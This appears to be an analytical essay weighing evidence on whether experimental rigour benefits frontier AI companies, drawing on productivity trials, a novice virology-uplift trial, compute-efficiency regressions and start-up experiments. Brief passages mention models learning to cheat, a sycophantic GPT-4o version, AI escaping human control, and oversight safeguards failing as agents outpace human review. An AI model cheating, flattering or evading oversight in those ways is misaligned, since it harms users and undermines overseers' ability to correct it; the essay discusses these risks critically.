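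The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect in this setting could have been close to zero. But the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is far outside that range. The trial is therefore better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down.

### What happened with newer models

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

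Both results are consistent with no speed-up, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

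Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but doesn't affect the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving on the remaining 70 tasks is only 7%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* concluded that newer models materially speed developers up, but that this type of trial had become unreliable. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments or giving everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more people would refuse to take part.

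Other evidence, none of it with a randomised control group, also points to a speed-up but doesn't settle its size. From transcripts of seven METR staff using a coding agent in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated this as a soft upper limit on their real gain. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one engineer produced work that AI models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that researchers' output had more than doubled, though some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree.

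In spring 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. This gap makes sense because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a chart of their data in an hour instead of two days. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

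Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It advises AI companies that run such surveys to ask about value instead of speed, and to prioritise asking managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. But companies can't correct their staff's answers by subtracting a standard amount, because METR knows of only one study, the trial with 16 developers, that compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure.

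### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. One of the biology trial's senior researchers writes in an essay for METR that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such scores worried people because a beginner with help from a good enough model might be able to make a dangerous virus. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement, which a written test doesn't measure.

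For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers preregistered their main measure, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

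The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that it had little power to detect a real effect. The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, and also with AI making it much less likely.

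The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% threshold. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because completion rates were very low, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, but these models probably didn't give novices a large one.

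### Forecasts of the laboratory result

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting world events.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
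|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit but large enough to show that these forecasts were wrong. If 27% had succeeded, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. Even if the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been below 1%.

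The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices. They expected about 30% of people with only the internet to succeed, and thought AI would raise that rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. Testing the models alone could not have revealed how much harder beginners found the work than the virologists expected. The comparison between the groups of forecasters is noisy, though, because only 17 virologists took part.

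Parry and colleagues also asked how the result changed people's estimates of the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. Companies could copy this exercise before an expensive evaluation. If no plausible result would change the decision, the evaluation may not be worth running.

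The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. When the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6. Forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, but most of them had been badly wrong about the first trial. People may also have become better at getting help from AI. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

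Trials like this are hard to finish in time to inform releases. METR's essay reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. This is sensible if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but the result would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can already download.

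### Teaching founders to test their ideas

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova randomly assigned 116 very young Italian start-ups to one of two versions of a ten-session business course. Both versions taught founders how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to write down a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. The other group followed their own intuitions about how to assess their ideas. Because both groups took a course, the trial measured the effect of the scientific method rather than of business training in general.

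According to the trial's entry in the Innovation Growth Lab database, 49% of the scientifically trained founders switched to a different idea at least once, compared with 21% of the others. 40% of the trained founders and 35% of the others gave up. Trained founders were no more likely to have earned anything after nine months, but their average revenue was higher.

With so few firms, these differences could easily have been due to luck or something particular to Milan in 2016. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues therefore ran three more trials and combined them with the first in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024), for a total of 759 firms. One founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, believed customers only wanted their problem solved and didn't care about technical details. To test this, the founder advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular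 devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of the business.

| Effect of the scientific training | Firms | Share that gave up | Major changes of direction per firm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
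| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The effect on giving up is the most convincing. It was positive in every trial, and trained founders stopped almost three weeks earlier on average. The four trials together did not confirm the original finding about changing direction, as the training had no clear effect on the average number of changes. Camuffo and colleagues instead found that trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. That would fit with people who test an idea, learn something and then settle on a direction. But this pattern came from the same data that did not confirm the original finding, so it needs to be tested on new data.

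The revenue result is fragile. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned €1.49 million, enough to add about €3,900 to the average of a group of 380. In a simple comparison of two groups this size, the difference in average revenue would have a standard error of about €6,000, so a gain of €7,000 could well be luck. Camuffo and colleagues get a stronger result, with a p-value of 0.03, from an analysis that allows for differences between instructors and between trials. I expect a few unusually successful firms to have a large effect on both analyses.

 

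Giving up more often isn't obviously good. Camuffo and colleagues describe a founder who estimates an idea's chance of success and commits to it if that chance exceeds a personal threshold. Otherwise, the founder moves to another idea if one looks promising enough, and gives up if none does. Scientific training could help founders find good ideas sooner and so commit more often. It could also make them more doubtful, which would raise the threshold and lead them to give up more often. The results suggest that doubt had the larger effect on giving up. Giving up saves money when the idea is bad, but a founder whose threshold rises from 30% to 40% will also drop ideas with a 35% chance of success, some of which would have worked. Nobody can observe what the abandoned ideas would have earned.

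Independent confirmation is also missing. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only the 2024 study, which shares researchers with the original and includes its data. The instructors also knew which version of the course they were teaching.

### How far the results apply to frontier companies

The trials of judgement apply fairly directly to frontier companies. Some of the experts who wrongly predicted a large speed-up worked at such companies, and staff there face the same lack of feedback when they estimate how much AI helps them. But assuming a smaller effect isn't always the right correction. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so people can overestimate how much a model helps its users while underestimating how quickly models improve.

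A frontier company could run its own version of the developer trial and, unlike METR, assign work to its employees instead of relying on volunteers. But the trial would sacrifice more engineering time as agents get faster. If an agent finishes in an hour what takes an engineer a week, every task in the group without AI takes up a week that the engineer could have spent on other work.

The start-up trials are harder to apply to frontier AI companies. The founders in the three later trials had about two and a half years of entrepreneurial experience on average, and only 36% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many frontier researchers learned to test hypotheses years ago, so a short course would probably change their habits less. Even among the founders, the training raised interviewers' ratings of how scientifically they made decisions by only about 0.3 on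 a 0-to-5 scale. The training might do more for executives who decide on launches, if they are less used to writing down what would change their minds.

Founders can also test an idea with a few interviews or an advertisement, and act on the result themselves. At a frontier company, a convincing test may need a training run that costs millions, and the researcher who gets the result may have to persuade someone else to act on it. High costs could make hypothesis testing less useful, because the company can afford fewer tests, or more useful, because each bad project it stops saves more money. We can't tell from the start-up trials which effect is larger.

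A company could run a randomised trial on some of its own decisions. It could require a written prediction and a pass mark for a random half of the proposed changes to its training recipe, then compare how many of the adopted changes in each group still help in a larger run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the founders' 9.8 points, it would need roughly 360 proposals in each group. That is feasible for small training experiments, but a similar trial of release decisions would take about 120 years at six releases a year. Evidence about how whole companies perform therefore has to come mostly from observational studies, such as those of firms that adopted A/B testing.

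## Whether rigour gives a company an advantage

If research rigour helps a company compete, careful companies should get more capability than careless ones from the same training compute. Nobody has ranked frontier companies by how carefully they experiment, so there is no direct test. The nearest substitute is to compare how efficiently companies train their models and ask how much of the difference rigour could explain.

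### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their results to proprietary methods or simply to more compute. For each model, they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, and calculated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. They then fitted this equation:

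ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + company + remainder

*y* is the score after a correction for lucky guesses, and *C* is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. The period term is the progress that all developers share. The company term is how much better or worse a developer's models do than their compute and release date predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

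Any of these terms can also be expressed as an amount of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69, the same gain as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and company effects explain 14 to 18%, with almost half left over. At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times as much compute. Many of the 809 models are small and come from developers with similar budgets, so other factors matter more among them than at the frontier, where a 5,000-fold difference in compute outweighs most of those factors.

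Methods mattered more for small models. Among the ten companies studied individually, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with company effects and shared progress contributing about equally.

### Why a company effect is not a measure of rigour

A company effect includes everything that makes a developer's models better than their compute and date predict, and careful experiments are only one possible cause. Mertens and colleagues also mention good data, fine-tuning, engineering and teacher models. A small model can learn from a larger teacher's answers, but the regression includes only the small model's compute. A company with a strong teacher will therefore look efficient even if it chose its recipe by guesswork.

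Better data could explain much of a company's advantage. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. These results are noisy and come from small runs and fairly easy tests. A company could get better text by testing its filters carefully or by buying text that nobody else has, and the study's regression would not distinguish between them.

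Companies may also optimise for particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a maths benchmark, efficiency varied much more between models, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on maths.

The estimates would be a strange way to rank companies by rigour. They put Microsoft at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers and DeepSeek at only 2.3 times, the lowest of the ten companies. Yet DeepSeek is known for using limited resources well. Epoch AI points out that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, took only 2.8 million chip-hours, although export controls limited the company's access to the best chips. DeepSeek's estimate may be low partly because the regression counts arithmetic operations, which leaves out savings from using chips well.

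The estimates are too imprecise to rank the frontier companies. The coefficients imply that Anthropic was about 9 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times, but the 95% range for OpenAI runs from about a fifth to more than 500 times as efficient. xAI's slightly higher estimate therefore doesn't count for or against its later decision to abolish the job title "researcher".

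Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for compute, date and company, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, a wider gap than the 26-fold one between Microsoft's and DeepSeek's company effects. If an organisation-wide habit largely determined efficiency, models from the same company would probably be more alike.

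Some of this spread is unrelated to rigour, since a model specialised for programming may do badly on a general exam. The company term is also a single average for the whole period, so if a company became more careful in 2024, the improvement would show up in the remainder. The spread can also support the case for rigour, because a company whose own models differ this much has a lot to gain from finding out beforehand which recipe will work.

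### How wrong compute figures would bias the result

In December 2026, Kaplan gave a very different account, writing that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent growth in capability. According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had long overestimated such figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

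Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the 2026 models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. Anthropic also benefits if people attribute its success to research instead of spending. But Kaplan has seen the real figures, which outsiders have had to guess.

The regression uses compute figures, which developers of large proprietary models rarely publish, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates for 16 models. If every compute figure in the data were ten times too high, only the regression's constant would change. An error in only some of the figures could distort the results. The other 793 models largely determine the slope, which is 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, so a tenfold overestimate for one of the 16 would wrongly attribute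 0.79 of that model's log-odds to compute.

If the figures for all of a company's models are ten times too high, its company effect comes out too low by the same amount, and the company looks a tenth as efficient as it is. If only one model's figure is too high, most of the error goes into that model's remainder. The table applies this to the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, keeping the slope fixed.

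| Contribution to the gain, in log-odds | As published | All OpenAI figures ten times too high | Only GPT-4.5's figure ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.5 |

Compute is still the largest contributor after a tenfold correction, but the company's contribution in the middle column more than triples. OpenAI's figures would have to be almost 50 times too high for the company effect to overtake compute, which would be a big error but perhaps not an absurd one. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 40 times the 10²⁶ that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. However, GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and Kaplan's disclosure was about Anthropic's compute.

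The published remainder of −1.3 is also suspicious. Taken literally, it means GPT-4.5 was far less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. That may be true, but an inflated compute figure would produce the same result.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates and found that compute was still the dominant factor. This supports the finding for models with published figures, but the repeat analysis leaves out many of the large proprietary models that matter most to the question.

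A bigger limitation is probably that the data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because nobody had recorded how much compute those models use while answering. When they included them, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains with little change in pretraining loss. Compute could therefore have been the main cause of progress until early 2025 and algorithms the main cause since.

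Even if Kaplan is right, a company with better algorithms isn't necessarily more rigorous, because finding them also takes compute. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

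In Tadepalli's model, the roughly 90-fold increase in this spending would make software progress more than seven times as fast, even with the same staff working no more carefully than before. This assumes that research kept the same share of the spending and that a dollar bought the same amount of compute in both years. The model's exponents are also assumptions and the real shares are secret, so the figure of seven is only illustrative. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) similarly assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

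### Start-ups that adopted A/B testing

Outside AI, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, compared thousands of technology start-ups before and after they began to experiment. They followed 35,918 firms from April 2015 to July 2018, using one database to see when each firm's website began to include A/B testing software and another to estimate its weekly page views. About one firm in six used such software at some point.

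Firms with the software had 280% more page views, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers made fairer comparisons.

| What the comparison allows for, with each step added in turn | Extra page views with A/B testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 280% |
| Lasting differences between firms | 46% |
| The number of other web technologies a firm uses | 11.8% |
| Each firm's own growth trend | 8.5% |

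Successful firms were more likely to adopt A/B testing, and firms often adopted it while adding other technology. This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between companies that experiment a lot and companies that don't. For example, Digital Data Design Institute's *Scaling Experimentation for a Competitive Edge* summarises a magazine article claiming that companies that run many tests outperform those that run few. The article was co-written by someone who worked for Eppo, which sells a testing platform. The claim may well be true, but in the start-up data the raw difference between firms that used A/B testing and firms that didn't was about 30 times as large as the most careful estimate of its effect.

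The remaining 10% or so could still have another cause. A firm might buy the software in the month it hires a good product manager, who would have improved the website anyway. Koning and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Page views weren't rising unusually fast in the year before adoption, and the benefit took about a year to appear. Adopting a cloud font library, which they used as a placebo, had no detectable effect.

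Firms also had more extreme outcomes after adopting A/B testing. They were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have a week with over 100,000 page views and 0.7 points more likely to have a week with none. Younger firms tended to fail sooner, while older ones tended to grow. This fits reasonably well with the randomised trials of scientific training, in which trained founders gave up more often.

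The size of the benefit is uncertain. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version later published in a journal, reports that performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use, several times the earlier estimate. When a result changes this much between versions of the same study, other reasonable choices of method might change it again. Hundreds of firms also stopped using the most popular tool after its maker ended the free plan in December 2017, which fits poorly with a very large benefit. They may have barely used it, but few businesses would give up something they believed was doubling their traffic.

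A start-up can test a new button within days and reverse the change if it fails. A frontier company can do the same with a chat window, so the study applies best to its product decisions. The study is weaker evidence about whether careful tests improve a training run that takes months. More page views also don't necessarily mean more profit, and having the software on a website doesn't show that managers acted on the results.

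### When testing pays for itself

The simplest economic argument for rigour is that tests prevent expensive failures. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of failing so badly that the company has to throw the model away. The expected loss is $20 million. If $5 million of tests halve the chance of failure, the expected loss falls to $10 million, so testing saves $5 million on average, before the cost of delay. In general, the average saving is

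run cost × reduction in the chance of failure − cost of tests − cost of delay

With these figures, the tests break even if they lower the chance of failure by five percentage points. The main objection is that small tests can't find problems that appear only at full scale, like the one that made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion tokens. If the tests found only a fifth of the faults, they would reduce the chance of failure from 20% to 16%, and the company would lose $1 million on average by running them.

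The example also assumes that repairs are free and that the tests never raise a false alarm. Suppose instead that each alarm leads to $10 million of extra work, and that the tests raise one for a fifth of sound recipes. The tests then catch genuine faults in 10% of runs and raise false alarms in another 16%, so the extra work costs $2.6 million on average and the saving falls to $2.4 million. Engineers may also notice a failing run halfway through and stop it, which cuts the loss from $100 million to $50 million. In that case the tests only break even, even with free repairs and no false alarms.

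Larger runs justify more testing. If the run costs $1 billion and the same $5 million of tests halves the same risk, the saving is $95 million. This also makes comparisons between companies less informative, because those with the biggest budgets have the most reason to test carefully. If they also build the best models, their budgets may explain both the careful testing and the better models.

If each day of delay costs a company $500,000 in lost sales, a ten-day delay would cancel a $5 million saving. Anthropic spent an average of more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at a frontier company the time a test takes may matter more than its price.

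Testing before a training run can save a company time by making a failed run less likely. If a failure would delay the company by three months, halving a 20% risk saves about nine days on average. Tests that hold up the run by less than that speed the company up, and many ablations need not hold it up at all, because staff can run them while others prepare data or wait for chips. The usual argument against rigour, that a company in a race can't wait, is stronger for tests that can begin only after the model is finished. Those tests delay a release directly, and much of what they prevent is harm to other people, which hardly appears in the company's accounts.

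### How long an efficiency lead lasts

Efficiency gains compound, so a small difference in research quality could become a large lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how quickly training methods improve. Epoch AI, in its summary, puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. If careful experiments let one company improve sevenfold a year while its competitors improve sixfold, after three years it will be about 1.6 times as efficient as they are.

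A competitor can make up for a disadvantage that size by spending more on compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, and a company growing at that rate increases its spending 1.6-fold in four months. The best form of the argument that compute dominates is that rigour may bring a real advantage, but one that is small compared with the differences in what companies spend.

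But once several companies have as much compute as investors, chipmakers and power grids will support, a 1.6-fold gain is hard to match. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same training budget because its developers had better experimental evidence on how to use that budget. Rigour should therefore matter most between companies with similar budgets, which are also the most likely to see each other as competitors.

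Leads also shrink when methods leak through papers and departing staff. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. If competitors improved at that rate, a company five times as efficient as they were would lose its lead within a year of ceasing to improve.

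| Yearly improvement by competitors | Time to close a fivefold lead |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 11 months |
| 16 times | 7 months |
| 60 times | 5 months |

The faster rates probably exaggerate the danger to an efficient leader. They depend partly on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Such models are easy to overtake on efficiency. Mertens and colleagues also concluded that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, based on the size of the company effects.

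Another reply to the argument about leaks is that habits are harder to copy than findings. A departing researcher can explain in an afternoon which learning rate worked. It takes much longer to teach a new employer to run fair baselines, repeat surprising results and drop a director's favourite idea when it fails. A company that keeps producing findings can stay ahead even if each one leaks within months. The start-up data offer modest support for this, since firms whose founders had worked at another start-up appeared to benefit more from A/B testing. The other firms had equal access to the software, so the advantage presumably lay in knowing what to test. The advantage isn't permanent, because a competitor can hire a whole team and gain its habits as well as its findings.

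### Bold bets

Some of the best decisions in AI went beyond the evidence available at the time. Around 2017, OpenAI sought far more compute than it had planned, based on a few projects. A company that had insisted on proof might have waited until chips were scarce and others had taken the lead. Waiting is especially risky with methods whose gains grow with scale, because a small test can make a valuable idea look useless.

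Business scholars have a similar disagreement. As Koning and colleagues explain, one tradition in strategy research holds that firms gain an advantage by making long-term commitments that are hard to reverse. Experimenters instead stay flexible for as long as they can. A frontier company needs both approaches, since it can change a training recipe next week but may have to order chips and data centres years before it knows what it will train on them.

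Famous bets are a biased sample because failed ones get less attention. Suppose 20 companies each make a bold bet with a 10% chance of success. On average two will succeed, and both can credit conviction over caution. If success is worth 15 times the stake, each bet is still worth making, but the two winners' stories don't show whether the odds were that good.

A rigorous company can still make bets. It can write down why it expects a bet to work, what results it should see after spending the first tenth of the budget, and what would make it stop. This takes little effort and leaves the bet just as bold. A leader may resist because staff and investors are less likely to commit to a plan when the conditions for abandoning it are public. This is a real drawback, but the company can keep the conditions private.

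### Recruitment and trust

A reputation for good science may help a company hire. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that firms that let their researchers take part in science, for instance by publishing, tended to offer lower pay. Comparing offers across different scientists would hide this discount, because better scientists tend to attract both more freedom and more money. If AI researchers have similar preferences, a company with a strong research culture could hire equally good people for less, or better people for the same money.

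However, Stern measured openness to science, not rigour. A company could let staff publish careless work, or keep their rigorous work secret. French-Owen's account of OpenAI suggests that researchers also value the freedom to choose problems that intrigue them, and people who want that freedom don't always have the patience to rerun a baseline. The evidence on biologists' choices is also old and comes from a different field.

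Rigour may also earn a company the trust of customers and regulators. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle payments should be willing to pay more for a model whose reported error rate it trusts. A regulator may ask fewer questions of a company whose past reports proved accurate.

Rigour is hard to see from outside a company. If customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful one will have spent more. Careless companies can also copy the outward signs of rigour. They can easily add error bars, publish a 200-page system card and call safety a science, even if no result ever changes a decision. These displays can then replace actual rigour, because the staff who write the documents have less time for experiments and executives can point to the documents when someone asks for evidence.

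A display of rigour can still be informative if a careless company would find it hard to imitate. Letting outsiders rerun a test, publishing the pass mark before the result, or reporting how earlier predictions turned out would be fairly easy for a careful company and could embarrass a careless one. A large customer can make such checks a condition of its contract. But customers will mostly ask about reliability in their own work, and they have less reason to pay for evidence about rare disasters that would mainly hurt other people.

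### Safety methods held as trade secrets

If rigour gives a company an advantage, the company has a reason to keep what it learns secret. This is ordinary business for a training recipe, but when a safety method is kept secret, fewer people benefit from it.

Suppose people who want help with weapons can choose among five equally capable models, and one company develops a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests to its model. The filter blocks 18% of all such requests if they are spread evenly and nobody switches models, but it prevents almost nothing if people try another model after a refusal. The full safety benefit requires all five companies to use the filter. The company that developed it may gain from its competitors' weaker protection, because its own product looks safer by comparison.

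A company should lose less by sharing safety methods than by sharing training recipes. It gets much of the benefit of a safety method by using it, whether or not anyone else does, and a disaster caused by a competitor's model could bring restrictions on the whole industry. Anthropic published its finding about inoculation prompting while using the method to train Claude, and the finding could help any developer whose models learn to cheat. One defence of secrecy is that companies would invest less in safety if they had to give away the results, which is plausible for methods that also improve the product. Some details are also better shared privately, because a full description of a filter can help people get around it.

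Safety knowledge is often hard to separate from commercial knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out, but readers can't check the reasoning, and other companies can't use the redacted evidence to judge their own risk.

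Anthropic's reason is commercially convenient, but it can also be a safety reason. In the same LessWrong thread, backslashN argued that low compute figures for frontier models are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, was based on the assumption that developers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer are enough to train a frontier model, groups with smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon build dangerous models, and publishing an efficiency gain would help them too. A sensible policy would be to share methods that make models safer and hold back methods that only make them cheaper to train. But when the same evidence would help with both, the company that owns it currently decides what others can see, and it profits from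 secrecy whether or not secrecy improves safety.

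## Whether learning by experiment is enough when a failure cannot be undone

Experiments have helped AI companies mostly because the companies could try again. Developers relied on Kaplan's flawed scaling law for two years, then trained better models. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If a model did something irreversible, such as helping someone start a pandemic or permanently escaping human control, developers might learn what went wrong too late to use that knowledge.

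### Release, watch and correct

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, strengthens the safeguards, and applies what it learns to the next system. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expects it to come through a series of steadily more useful systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that early release gives society time to adapt.

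Learning by experiment works only if the next system is enough like the current one for the lessons to carry over. Real use also has to reveal problems that tests miss, and the company has to notice and fix them before it builds something much more capable. Every failure along the way must also be small enough to recover from.

OpenAI has some good evidence that it can learn from real use. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused the model's internal deployment and turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which is more convincing than a better test score alone. But the failures came from internal use, which a company can stop much more easily than it can recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

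Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for today's models, provided that a company uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also defends OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. The fears about how people would use it turned out to be wrong, but a gradual release let OpenAI test them while it could still change course.

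Mowshowitz disagrees with OpenAI about whether lessons from current systems will keep applying to more capable ones. Even if capability rises smoothly, a safeguard can stop working suddenly. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action is useful only until an agent acts faster than anyone can read. He expects safeguards to fail at about the time failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

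### What the Wright brothers tested

Wilbur and Orville Wright invented the aeroplane without an adequate theory of flight. They found that the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, and they had to learn by building things and testing them.

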